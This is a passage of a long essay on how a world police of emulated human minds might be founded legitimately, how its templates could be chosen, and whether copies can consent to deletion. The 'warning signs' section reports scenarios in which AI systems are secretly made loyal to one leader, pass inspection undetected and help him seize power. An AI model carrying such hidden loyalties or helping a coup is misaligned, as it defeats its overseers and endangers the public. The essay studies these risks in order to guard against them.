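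Kelsen's answer doesn't help someone decide whether to obey the founders, and Schmitt's is far too favorable to them. Napoleon announced in 1804 that he was the constituent power. Verdugo (2023), in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, writes that the theory was also used to support the Pinochet constitution in Chile and Hugo Chávez's project in Venezuela, and argues that such leaders did not have to distort it. Verdugo also doubts that a people can choose freely in a crisis, which is when constitutions usually change. The founders of an emulation police would almost certainly be acting in a crisis, or would claim to be.

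Loughlin's view is more useful because it treats a founding as unfinished. People could later confirm or reject the founders' claim to act for the world, provided they were still able to.

### What later consent would have to look like

Founders who took power by force would not be unusual. Hume argues in *Of the Original Contract* that almost all governments on record began in usurpation or conquest, "without any pretence of a fair consent". Even in the English Revolution of 1688, which his contemporaries admired as a model of consent, a majority of seven hundred men decided for nearly ten million people. If a bad origin ruled out legitimacy for ever, hardly any state would be legitimate.

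Hume thought that a government with an illegitimate origin could become legitimate over time. People obey a new dynasty out of fear at first, but after a few generations they regard it as their own. He based their duty to obey not on a promise but on society's need for government to survive, which is the same however the government began.

But Hume also explains why quiet obedience is not consent. He compares a poor labourer, who cannot afford to leave the country, with a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. He also imagines a usurper whose troops are so disciplined that nobody murmurs against him for a dozen years. When the old prince returns with an army, the people, who had kept quiet only because of the usurper's garrisons, welcome the prince with joy.

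Emulations would make a long reign even weaker evidence of acceptance. Hume observes that a usurper's own soldiers may all wish for his fall, and that he is safe only because none of them knows what the others want. Such a regime can collapse quickly once the soldiers learn that they agree, so one that lasts for generations has usually won over at least the people who carry out its orders. Founders who reset their emulated enforcers to a loyal template would never have to win them over, so their regime could last for centuries without anyone outside the founding group having accepted it.

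The philosopher Bernard Williams offered a stricter test. According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), Williams began from the need for order and safety, which he called the first political question. A tyrant can provide order through terror, but then people fear the tyrant instead of one another. To count as a government, a regime must offer each subject a justification that makes sense to them, and their acceptance doesn't count if the regime's own coercive power produced it. For example, the test excludes approval that comes only from indoctrination in compulsory schools.

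Aytac thinks Williams's test excludes too much. Some people may accept a state because its power over others is part of their identity, as when they take pride in what its army does abroad. The state's power has produced their acceptance, even though the state has not coerced them. This is a fair criticism of the test as a definition of domination, but the example offers little reassurance about a world police. If citizens of the founding countries approve of the enforcers because the enforcers control foreigners, the foreigners' consent is what matters.

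Hume's ship and Williams's test suggest that later consent would count only if people learned about the order from sources the founders did not control, could refuse without punishment, and knew that a refusal would take effect. Such consent could make the order legitimate from then on, but it would not make the original seizure right. If a successful vote afterwards excused the seizure, anyone with a lead in the technology would have a reason to take power first and hold the vote later.

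### By treaty, by force or by coalition

Founders could start with a treaty in which states agree on a charter before anyone runs enforcers in large numbers. The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) recommends this route for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It calls for a UN framework convention and a study of a possible UN agency.

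A treaty has the best claim to initial consent, although a few states usually write it. Fifty nations signed the UN Charter in 1945, but according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the United States and Britain did most of the drafting. Those two countries, the Soviet Union and China had settled the outline in 1944 and could veto amendments that smaller countries proposed. The US State Department chose which civil society groups attended the final conference, and invited neither supporters of world government nor isolationists. The Charter provided for a review conference in 1955, but it never took place, so the smaller members did not get the promised chance to reconsider together the terms they had agreed to but done little to shape.

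They also took a smaller risk than the signatories of an emulation treaty would. The drafters expected the UN to have a serious military force, but the committee meant to direct it was effectively defunct by 1948, so a state that came to regret joining did not have to fear a UN army. If an emulation police worked as planned, the treaty's members would have much more to fear, so their initial consent would have to justify far more.

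At the other extreme, a single state or company might use its enforcers to impose an order on everyone else. Japan is the most encouraging precedent for such an order becoming legitimate. In 1946, American occupation officials drafted most of the country's post-war constitution in little more than a week. Albert (2017), in *Constitutions Imposed with Consent?*, points out that under the usual definition, a people cannot consent to an imposed constitution. Yet Japan's was still in force more than six decades after the occupation ended, and Law (2013), in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, questions whether it was really imposed. Japanese officials took part in adopting it, and some of its rights were already familiar from the previous constitution.

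Japan's acceptance of its constitution is evidence of consent because the occupiers gave up their power over the country. Japanese voters and politicians could then have amended the constitution, but they did not. A world ruler could hold a referendum on a charter, but a yes vote would be very weak evidence of consent if enforcers stood at every polling station. For an order founded by coercion to become legitimate, the ruler would have to give other people the power to stop the enforcers before asking them what they wanted.

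Founders could also begin with a coalition of leading states. Some of the people affected would then have a say through their own governments, while everyone else would live under an order that foreigners had designed. To gain the outsiders' consent later, the coalition would have to admit them on terms they could help to change.

### Forethought's case for a coalition

*AGI and World Government* (January 2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, sets out an argument for the coalition route. The paper is about AI, so applying it to emulations is an inference. The argument starts with the builders of the first AGI, who must decide whose instructions it should follow. The obvious answer is the project's governing board. If AI then improves itself quickly enough, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other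 military power without bloodshed. It would then be a de facto world government, even though nobody had decided to create one, and others would regain power only if the project chose to give it back.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it lasts, and how much the project can do without outsiders. Founders of an emulation police would probably gain power more slowly if each emulation needed thousands of chips. But they would face the same choice about whose instructions the enforcers follow, and unless they arranged otherwise, the enforcers would answer to them.

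Forethought considers a company the least likely to become a world government, because its own state could watch it and take it over. No higher authority could do this to a government, though other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chips. If a company did succeed, its chief executive or a few large shareholders would rule.

Forethought prefers several governments to one because the others could oppose any member that turned authoritarian. But it acknowledges that a coalition would be harder for outsiders to check. A coalition would have more military power than any single member, could include every country essential for making chips, and would leave fewer strong countries outside. Its members therefore have to restrain one another, since outsiders may be unable to.

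One argument against including every country is feasibility. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. Another argument is that including every country would add relatively little moral diversity. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Most of the beings affected would also be future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither arrangement represents.

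The third and most controversial reason is that a global body might be more likely than the coalition to turn authoritarian. Forethought infers this from a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of being governed by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

These figures are a weak basis for leaving people out. Nearly a third of the coalition's own citizens were open to authoritarian rule, and people who accept a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one. The argument from diversity concerns how many viewpoints reach the decision-makers. It doesn't address what exclusion means for the excluded, who would live under somebody else's police either way. Forethought holds these views weakly, and argues only that the prospect of a world government makes a coalition more desirable than it would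 otherwise be, not that it is best all things considered.

MacAskill's companion note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It concedes that this choice is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* raises a practical objection to such exclusion, warning that governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it.

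Under Forethought's proposal, countries that stay out but agree not to train the most advanced models would receive part of the profits, access to some AI services and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. This would be fairer and would give outsiders less reason to steal the technology, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres.

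This might well keep the peace, but it would not give the outsiders control. Under the draft treaty, the project's voting members decide which countries are in good standing, and a country that loses that status loses the benefits and all AI-related trade. In Pettit's terms, the outsiders would enjoy their share by permission. A world police would also find it difficult to make the promise about sovereignty, because inspectors who needed a government's agreement to enter its country could not catch that government building a plague.

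### Promises to hand power back

Forethought also addresses the problem of an unrepresentative founding by making the founding arrangement temporary. Nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and people may do much better with more thought and help from advanced AI. The draft treaty therefore sets up an interim arrangement with fixed voting weights, and requires a definitive one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

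The model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries started it in 1964 under an interim agreement. According to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, its committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. Negotiations ran late, but SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* records that some 80 countries agreed in 1971 to broaden control of the system, and that the new agreement took effect in February 1973. So founders sometimes keep such promises. However, a police force would give its founders a means of forcing other countries to accept the old terms, which satellites that relay telephone calls did not give the United States.

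Roman dictators commanded armed force and usually gave it up. In an emergency the Senate would ask a consul to name a dictator, who could command the other magistrates for up to six months. Machiavelli, who admired the office, stressed that a dictator could not abolish the city's old institutions or take away the authority of the Senate or the people. The consuls and tribunes stayed in office throughout. The soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, so a dictator who refused to leave would have had to persuade them to help him against their own city.

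By the first century BC, many soldiers depended on their generals for land and money. Sulla marched on Rome with such an army, and in 82 BC he became dictator with no fixed term and the authority to remake the constitution. He later resigned voluntarily, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The old limit on a dictator's term had depended on soldiers who would not help a commander break it, and enforcers copied from a founder's loyal follower would be much more like Sulla's army.

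Loughlin reports that Schmitt distinguished a commissarial dictatorship, which suspends normal procedures to save an existing state, from a sovereign dictatorship, which replaces the old order with a new one. The early Roman dictatorship was commissarial. The founders of a world police would have to be sovereign dictators at least in part, since there would be no earlier world constitution to restore. A six-month limit works when everyone knows who will take over afterward. The founders would have to create their own successors, and could keep putting off the handover on the grounds that the successors were not ready.

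A deadline also does little to limit emergency powers if those in power can extend it. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. The Reichstag renewed it in 1937 and 1939, after the Nazis had banned every other party, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. Chang describes how "temporary provisions" froze the constitution in 1948 and sustained Chiang Kai-shek's dictatorship in Taiwan in the name of fighting communism. Formal revision came only in 1991, sixteen years after Chiang's death. An emulated ruler would not die, and the emergency could last as long as anyone anywhere might build a dangerous weapon.

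MacAskill's draft sets a deadline for the definitive arrangement but no penalty for missing it. Amending the treaty requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the voting equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them, so the founders could postpone the deadline without anyone else's votes.

### Warning signs

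Outsiders would need an early way to tell whether the founders meant to keep their word. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three conditions that make it easier for a small group to seize a state with AI: a workforce loyal to individual leaders, loyalties hidden inside the AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. By analogy, each condition suggests what outsiders could look for when a few people use emulations to found an order.

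Enforcers can become loyal to individual leaders without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, a military in a hurry trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. Founders who used emulations could skip the training and copy someone already devoted to them. It would be a bad sign if the enforcers' standing orders named a person to obey, or left out what to do when a commander's order was illegal. It would be worse if the founders dismissed human soldiers and police before any court could give the enforcers orders. The force could be small, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

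Hidden loyalties can pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. The report describes a scenario in which the head of a US government project replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On his orders, they make every later system secretly loyal to him. The military tests these systems, finds nothing, and deploys them. Eventually his robots surround the White House. With emulations, the equivalent danger is that a founder's loyal copies prepare the next templates. Outsiders should worry if only the founders' staff can examine a template, if nobody can confirm that the working enforcers came from the template that inspectors saw, or if enforcers train their own replacements. Passing a test would be only weak reassurance, since a template might be loyal to an old friend whom no tester thought to ask about.

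Exclusive access is harder to interpret. Founders who let nobody else run emulations might be trying to prevent an arms race, and Forethought's proposal includes a monopoly on AGI for that reason. It would be more telling if founders concealed how many copies they ran, or used copies as private advisers on elections, propaganda and gaps in the law. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse, because a founder with thousands of loyal experts could alter templates in ways that outside inspectors lacked the skill to detect.

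None of these signs proves bad intentions. Honest founders facing a real threat might rush, keep secrets and rely on people they trusted.

### Commitments that a power-seeker would avoid

Since honest and dishonest founders would make much the same promises, outsiders should look for actions that cost an honest founder little and a power-seeker a great deal. Generous payments don't qualify, because someone about to control the world's wealth could easily afford them. A pledge to respect sovereignty is cheap as well, if the person making it can break it later. The useful commitments give other people the means to stop the founders. Some of those below adapt proposals for AI, and others follow from the Roman and German cases:

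- Founders could give other governments switches that shut down the enforcers' hardware, and let them try the switches without warning. MacAskill's proposal gives every founding member's leaders such a switch over the project's data centres, as a guard against the United States. Giving some to countries outside the coalition would be more convincing, but would also increase the risk that an attacker might switch off the police first.
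- They could encrypt the templates and divide the key, so that nobody could start new copies without the agreement of two thirds of the keyholders. The same proposal does this with the files that make up an AI model. It works only if nobody has kept an unencrypted copy, so outsiders would have to be present from the first scan.
- They could place much of the hardware on other countries' territory, where the founders could not simply seize it. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States.
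- They could obtain enforcers from several independent suppliers and never let one person command enough of them to stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend both rules for military AI.
- They could leave every country's courts, police and human soldiers in place until a permanent charter took effect. A power-seeker would want to disarm these first. Keeping them would also provide what Rome had, institutions ready to take power back.
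- They could arrange for the enforcers to shut down on a fixed date unless a body that the founders did not control voted to continue. Delay would then cost the founders their power, whereas under the Enabling Act the government's own supporters could keep it going.
- They could bar themselves, and any copies made from them, from holding office under the permanent charter.

An honest founder would lose some speed and secrecy by adopting these measures, and in a true emergency that loss might be serious. The sacrifice would be smallest before anyone knew who would get the technology first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections while they are unsure who will win. Once a group knows it will win, each of these commitments means giving up power it already expects to hold.

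## Who chooses the minds that are copied

Founders who kept all these promises, and barred themselves from office, would still have to decide whose minds to scan. No appointment in ordinary government is closely comparable, because whoever picks a template fills every post at once with the same judgement, blind spots and loyalties. If the template trusts confident old scientists too readily, every laboratory inspector in the world will do the same. A minister who appoints a bad police chief fills only one post badly, and colleagues and successors may limit the damage.

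If 1 per cent of candidates would abuse the job and no test can identify them, a force of 10,000 separately recruited officers will contain about a hundred abusers, and almost certainly not a majority. A force of 10,000 copies of one candidate has a 99 per cent chance of containing no abusers and a 1 per cent chance of consisting entirely of them. The average number of abusers is the same, so which force is better depends on the job. If one corrupt inspector could let a plague out, a hundred of them around the world would be very dangerous, and the copies would usually be safer. If the main fear is that the police will seize power, separate recruitment is safer, because a hundred abusers would be manageable but a force made up entirely of abusers would be catastrophic.

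Copying also helps people who want to defeat the police. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find a psychological weakness, then use it against the whole "copy clan". A smuggler who stole the template could rehearse a lie on copies thousands of times before trying it on a real inspector.

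### Four powers over a template

Choosing a template involves four powers, which different people could hold: nominating candidates, vetting them, editing or training the template after the scan, and retiring it. Anyone who controls nominations can make honest vetting useless by putting forward only friends, and anyone who controls editing can undo the results of both nomination and vetting. People tend to think of nomination and vetting because those resemble ordinary appointments.

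Editing is probably the most dangerous of the four. Voters might approve a candidate whom the founders' staff then train for a month, using Shulman's method of teaching thousands of copies in different ways and keeping the best performers. The result might no longer be the person the voters approved. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of later changes and approve or veto them. The person as first scanned could interview the trained version and refuse to let it serve. This would be a good check on tampering if someone other than the editors ran the interview, because the editors could keep restarting the earlier version until it agreed. The check would not catch faults the person had from the beginning.

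Founders could make a police force obedient without editing any of the minds in it. They could accept whichever templates others proposed, then retire each one whose copies refused an order, until only obedient templates remained. The people who command the enforcers should therefore not also decide which templates to retire.

### What the agreement of a million copies is worth

Enforcers could make important decisions by majority vote, but this is a weaker safeguard if they are copies of one template, because their errors are not independent. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a larger jury is more reliable than a smaller one, and approaches certainty as it grows, if each member is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent. For example, if each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 independent jurors is right about 98 per cent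 of the time.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of judges and r the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means that one judge's mistakes are no guide to another's and 1 means that they make the same mistakes. If the judges are independent, averaging their estimates divides the variance of the error by N. If they are correlated, it multiplies the variance by (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The panel is therefore as good as this number of independent judges:

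effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As the number of judges N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between judges. With r = 0.2, a million judges count as about five, and a second million would add almost nothing. Identical copies that see the same evidence have a correlation close to 1, so a million of them count as about one.

| Correlation between errors | Five judges count as | A million judges count as |
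|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody can measure r for emulations yet, but repeated guesses by one person are a fairly close substitute for guesses by several copies of that person. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) compared repeated guesses by one person with guesses by different people, using 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors estimated how many small objects filled a container shaped like a champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Averaging an unlimited number of one person's guesses would be about as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.6 to 2.1 different people, or about 1.5 without the effects of learning.

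This is because each person had a bias that stayed the same from guess to guess, and averaging someone's own guesses removes only the random noise. The bias varied about twice as much between people as the noise did within one person, which corresponds to a correlation of about two thirds, as in the fourth row of the table. Copies of a template would share all of the template's bias.

Combining one person's guesses worked better when they were made more than about six days apart, and an unlimited number of them was as accurate as combining guesses from 1.9 to 2.5 people. Time and separate experience would probably make copies more independent too, but a reset erases that experience. An operator who resets enforcers to keep their loyalties uniform therefore also keeps them prone to the same mistakes.

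Researchers have found even higher correlations among copies of an AI model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of copies of one language model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of copies of another. In one test, enlarging a jury from one member to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

Different models are not very independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of a hundred people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges of the same quality. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average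 correlation of 0.206 among ten models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Applying these results to emulations is an inference, and templates from different people might well do better. In Kohli's data, panels of people were worth roughly twice as many independent judges as the panel of models. But nobody had selected those people for the same qualities, as an examining board would. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Choosing the most impressive candidate from every country might have a similar effect.

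One excellent judge can be better than five mediocre ones, even if the five are independent. Kohli's best single model matched or beat the whole panel, but Kohli could identify that model only because the right answers were already known. Founders choosing a police force would not have the right answers for the decisions that matter most.

### Jury theorems with correlated votes

Mathematicians and philosophers have produced many versions of Condorcet's theorem that allow for correlated votes. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that anything that influences several votes at once threatens their independence, including shared evidence and the temperature of the courtroom. Under assumptions that Dietrich and Spiekermann find plausible, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability never approaches certainty.

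Shared evidence limits how reliable a larger force can become. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If 5 per cent of alarms came from doctored sensor data that would deceive any careful observer, even an enormous force would be right only 95 per cent of the time. Adding templates would not help unless the new minds had their own sensors, since they would otherwise see the same false data.

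*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) gives more hopeful conditions. With a suitable voting rule, a large society can still reach the right answer if the average covariance between voters (how much their votes vary together) becomes small as the population grows. A human electorate might meet this condition, because most pairs of strangers share few influences. A growing police force copied from a fixed set of templates would not, because each new copy is as closely related to the existing copies as they are to one another.

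Deference makes matters worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann model otherwise independent voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader. If each voter alone is right with probability p, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right only when each voter's probability of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2p). For voters who are right three times in four, that limit is one third, and police officers probably defer to their commanders more often than that.

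### Five templates and one flawed examination

Several templates would still be much safer than one if their faults were independent. Suppose that five templates supply equal shares of the force, that any three of them can control it, and that each has a 0.1 probability of being corrupt. The probability that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

With a single template, the risk would have been 0.1. Now suppose the same examiners vet all five, and there is a 0.02 probability that something goes wrong with the vetting that makes all five corrupt. Perhaps someone has bribed the chief examiner. The probability of a corrupt majority becomes

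0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.028

which is more than three times as high. A little of the increase comes from the fact that each template is now slightly more likely to be corrupt, with a probability of 0.118 instead of 0.1. But if the other risks fell just enough to keep each template's total at 0.1, the probability of a corrupt majority would still be about 0.025.

Using nine templates instead of five would reduce the risk from independent corruption almost tenfold, to 0.0009, but the total risk, including the shared flaw, would still be 0.021. Keeping five templates and halving the probability of the flaw would lower the total to about 0.018. The founders would therefore gain more from a second, separate examining board than from four more templates.

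The shared flaw does even more damage to a scheme like Shulman's joint teams, in which any one honest member can raise the alarm. Such a scheme fails only if all five templates are corrupt. The probability of that is 1 in 100,000 if their faults are independent, but about 1 in 50 with the shared flaw.

These probabilities are only illustrative, but they also show why a low average correlation is not very reassuring. In the example with the flaw, the correlation between any two templates' corruption is only about 0.15, but it matters so much because it comes from a single event that corrupts all of them together.

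### Five ways to choose

The simplest scheme would be for the founders to copy themselves. They know their own aims, and they would avoid a search that might take months. But their control of the police would then amount to capture from the first day, unless others could remove or overrule them. The scheme might also be unsafe for the founders, because a copy of an ambitious person is also ambitious, and a thousand armed copies might see no reason to take orders from the original.

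Under professional vetting, psychologists, judges and experienced police officers would choose the minds to be copied. They could put each candidate's copies through the staged tests that Shulman proposed. Someone could capture the scheme by bribing the examiners or controlling their appointment. Even without a plot, it could go wrong if examiners trained in the same way all approved people like themselves. Loyalty tests can also fail. Aldrich Ames passed two CIA polygraph examinations while he was selling secrets to Moscow. A similar failure in testing a template could let in an entire force of traitors instead of one.

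Rival blocs could each nominate candidates and veto one another's. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem for "treaty bots", digital minds that enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. If both parties build the bot together, the more skilled one may hide a flaw that the other cannot find. The less skilled party could instead design the bot and let the more skilled party inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled party can build something good enough. Emulation would make the second arrangement easier, because a country that could never design an advanced AI might still have a wise judge to nominate. That country would also need its own scanner, or at least its own technicians present when someone else's was used, to be sure that the file contained that judge.

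A veto protects each bloc against the others' loyalists, but a bloc that was happy with the current template could also use its veto to keep that template in service by rejecting every successor. In 1981 China kept blocking a third term for Kurt Waldheim as UN Secretary-General while the United States blocked Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, until the Security Council settled on Javier Pérez de Cuéllar. Blocs could also agree to accept one another's loyalists. People who belonged to no bloc would be unable to nominate or veto anyone.

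An election would give those people a vote and so has the most obvious claim to popular authority. But voters would see how a candidate behaved in public, not when alone with a prisoner. A majority might deliberately choose someone who despised a minority. A rich faction could buy publicity or, eventually, create new voters. Bostrom and Shulman warn that when people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Elections would also restrain enforcers less than politicians, who behave well partly because they hope to be re-elected, since a copy that will exist for one day has no such reason.

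Choosing templates by lot makes it hard to bribe the winners in advance. Athens filled its Council of 500 this way each year, although it elected its generals. With 500 members, individual oddities largely cancel out, and a group that makes up a tenth of the citizens will almost certainly have some seats. If only five templates were drawn, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none came from such a group, and the winners' oddities would spread through the whole force. The templates would also have to be drawn from volunteers, who might be unusual. Someone could capture the scheme by deciding who was allowed to volunteer, rigging the draw, or editing the winners afterwards.

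A mixture seems better than any of these alone. From 1268 Venice chose its doges through alternating rounds of voting and drawing lots, which made it hard for a family to know whom to bribe. For templates, each bloc and some elected bodies could nominate candidates, separate boards could reject the unfit without seeing one another's verdicts, and a public draw could choose among those who remained. Different people would control training and retirement. The process would be slow, which matters if a rival is only months behind, and it would fail if a technician could swap the winner's file for another.

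### Whether a person can agree to be copied, reset and deleted

A chosen candidate would have to agree to die during the scan and then to be run as millions of copies, most of which would be deleted after a single shift. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that no one should make a digital mind that is capable of informed consent work without it.

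*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma by combining brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, the staff delete copies of her, erase her memories after unwelcome choices, and deceive her into thinking she has escaped. They find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just come back from a pleasant holiday. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs her, including destruction, deception and brainwashing. They doubt that her consent could justify it, because she could not consent to the process that shaped her before it had made her capable of consenting, and she could not give informed consent while the staff were deceiving her.

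A template made from one person avoids the first of these problems. The volunteer would have formed their values in an ordinary life, and could take advice, read the terms and refuse. If they agreed, every copy would wake up remembering that it had agreed. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, quotes a respondent who thought that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving in this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. That may be true when the copy first wakes up, but it is less certain at the end of a shift, when the copy faces deletion.

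### Psychological continuity and the objections to it

Much depends on whether deleting a copy is a kind of death. Shulman draws on Parfit's view that what matters in survival is "Relation R", which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which can link a woman of eighty to the child she no longer remembers being. One person can have these links to many successors, so a volunteer could have what matters in survival through every copy.

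On this view, the loss from deleting a copy depends on what only that copy had. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents with memories and commitments. Two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so ending one need not frustrate them while the other continues. As their experiences diverge, each copy gains something the other lacks, and the potential harm of deleting either one grows. If the argument applies to emulations, deleting an enforcer after one day does much less harm than deleting it after ten years.

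The total loss could still be large. A million enforcers on one-day shifts would lose about 2,700 years of experience every day. Someone who accepts Parfit's view would consider this a great deal of forgetting. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, some supporters of emulation think that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, which would mean that a million people die each day.

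One objection comes from within Parfit's own view. Relation R connects the volunteer to every copy, but it does not connect a copy at the end of a shift to the fresh copy that replaces it, because the fresh copy doesn't remember the shift and won't carry out any intention formed during it. The two are more like twins, and few people would agree to die just because they had a twin. A follower of Parfit can answer that these twins differ by only a day and that people survive forgetting a day, but this answer is good only for short shifts.

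Bernard Williams described a case that makes many people doubt that psychological continuity is what matters. Suppose someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that a surgeon will first replace your memories with someone else's. Most people would still be terrified, so they seem to care about what will happen to them even if their psychology does not continue. An enforcer might likewise find little comfort in knowing that someone else with its memories would start work in the morning.

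Other philosophers think a person is a living human animal. If they are right, the volunteer dies during the scan, and each copy is a new person who wrongly remembers signing the agreement. The volunteer's signature would then give no one permission to use the copies, since none of them signed the agreement.

Even if Parfit is right about survival, the copies could still suffer. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. If a template regards deletion calmly but finds the work miserable, then on their view a million copies would together suffer a million times as much as one.

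### Consent that a copy can withdraw

*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), an article about digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony, asks whether people can take back their consent to a duplicate, and whether they can give it at all, since nobody can truly consent to be a slave. Both questions also apply to the advance agreements Hanson proposed on Overcoming Bias.

The questions are connected because being able to leave distinguishes a hard job from slavery. Agreement in advance might justify starting a copy, but not forcing it to continue after it has changed its mind. A copy that no longer wanted to be deleted could ask the operator to save it for later or to let it live as a civilian. Saving a copy costs little compared with running it, but Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups. Keeping a promise to run millions of them later could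 also become very expensive.

Operators might prefer to make copies more willing to sacrifice themselves. Shulman points out that even a volunteer who cared only about their own future selves would want this to some extent. If A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, A would probably do best if B and C also cared equally about each other. So the volunteer might agree to training that made the copies more willing to sacrifice themselves for one another.

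Approval after training is poor evidence of consent. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* compares an agent that succeeds in a project and then makes an informed change of goals with one that fails and has its objection erased. Both may end up approving of what happened. Bostrom and Shulman argue that consent is not always enough. People could engineer it, or an unusually compliant person could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass. They also advise against creating minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

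Interviewers independent of the operator could ask a random sample of copies, near the end of their shifts, whether they still agreed to be deleted. If one in a thousand did not, the operator of a force of a million copies on daily shifts would delete a thousand unwilling people every day. Some staged tests would still need deception, but the volunteer could agree in advance to limits on it, as people do in psychology experiments.

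An order that relied on unwilling copies would fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of minimal moral acceptability. It would not be benign either, because a benign order must justify itself to its enforcers, among others. Founders could rarely invoke the exception for grim alternatives, since they would need only a handful of volunteers from billions of people. If nobody volunteered after an honest description of the job, that would be strong evidence that the terms were unacceptable.

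Founders might instead deny that emulations are persons. Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. Founders who chose an emulation because they wanted a particular person's conscience and judgement would find it awkward to argue that the emulation is not a person.

Enforcers can be treated as persons without each having a vote. Bradley and Saad count disenfranchisement among the wrongs done to Emma, but a million near-identical voters could choose their own overseers and capture the order legally. Bostrom and Shulman accept that there can be practical reasons to limit the political power of copies even if they have the same moral status as everyone else. Copies of one template could share a single vote, while each kept the right to complain to a court.

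A right to stop work would also protect everyone else, since rulers have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire. Copies' refusals would be as closely correlated as their mistakes. If one copy found an order to shoot protesters intolerable, nearly all of them would, so the massacre would not happen anywhere. But a smuggler with a sufficiently moving lie could also make the whole force stop work, unless it included copies of other templates whom the lie did not persuade. Founders who wanted complete obedience would look for someone who never refused, so examiners should be wary of any candidate who carried out every order in the staged tests.

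## Whether enforcement can be limited to preventing catastrophe

An enforcer with a conscience can refuse an improper order only if someone has settled what orders may be for. The charter would do this in a mandate, which lists the purposes for which the enforcers may use force. Founders who wanted the rest of the world to accept their police would probably keep the list very short, promising that the enforcers would prevent catastrophe and leave everything else to existing governments. This promise would be easier to accept than a broader one because people disagree about taxes, borders and religion, but hardly anyone wants a plague that kills a billion people.

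### The vulnerable world hypothesis

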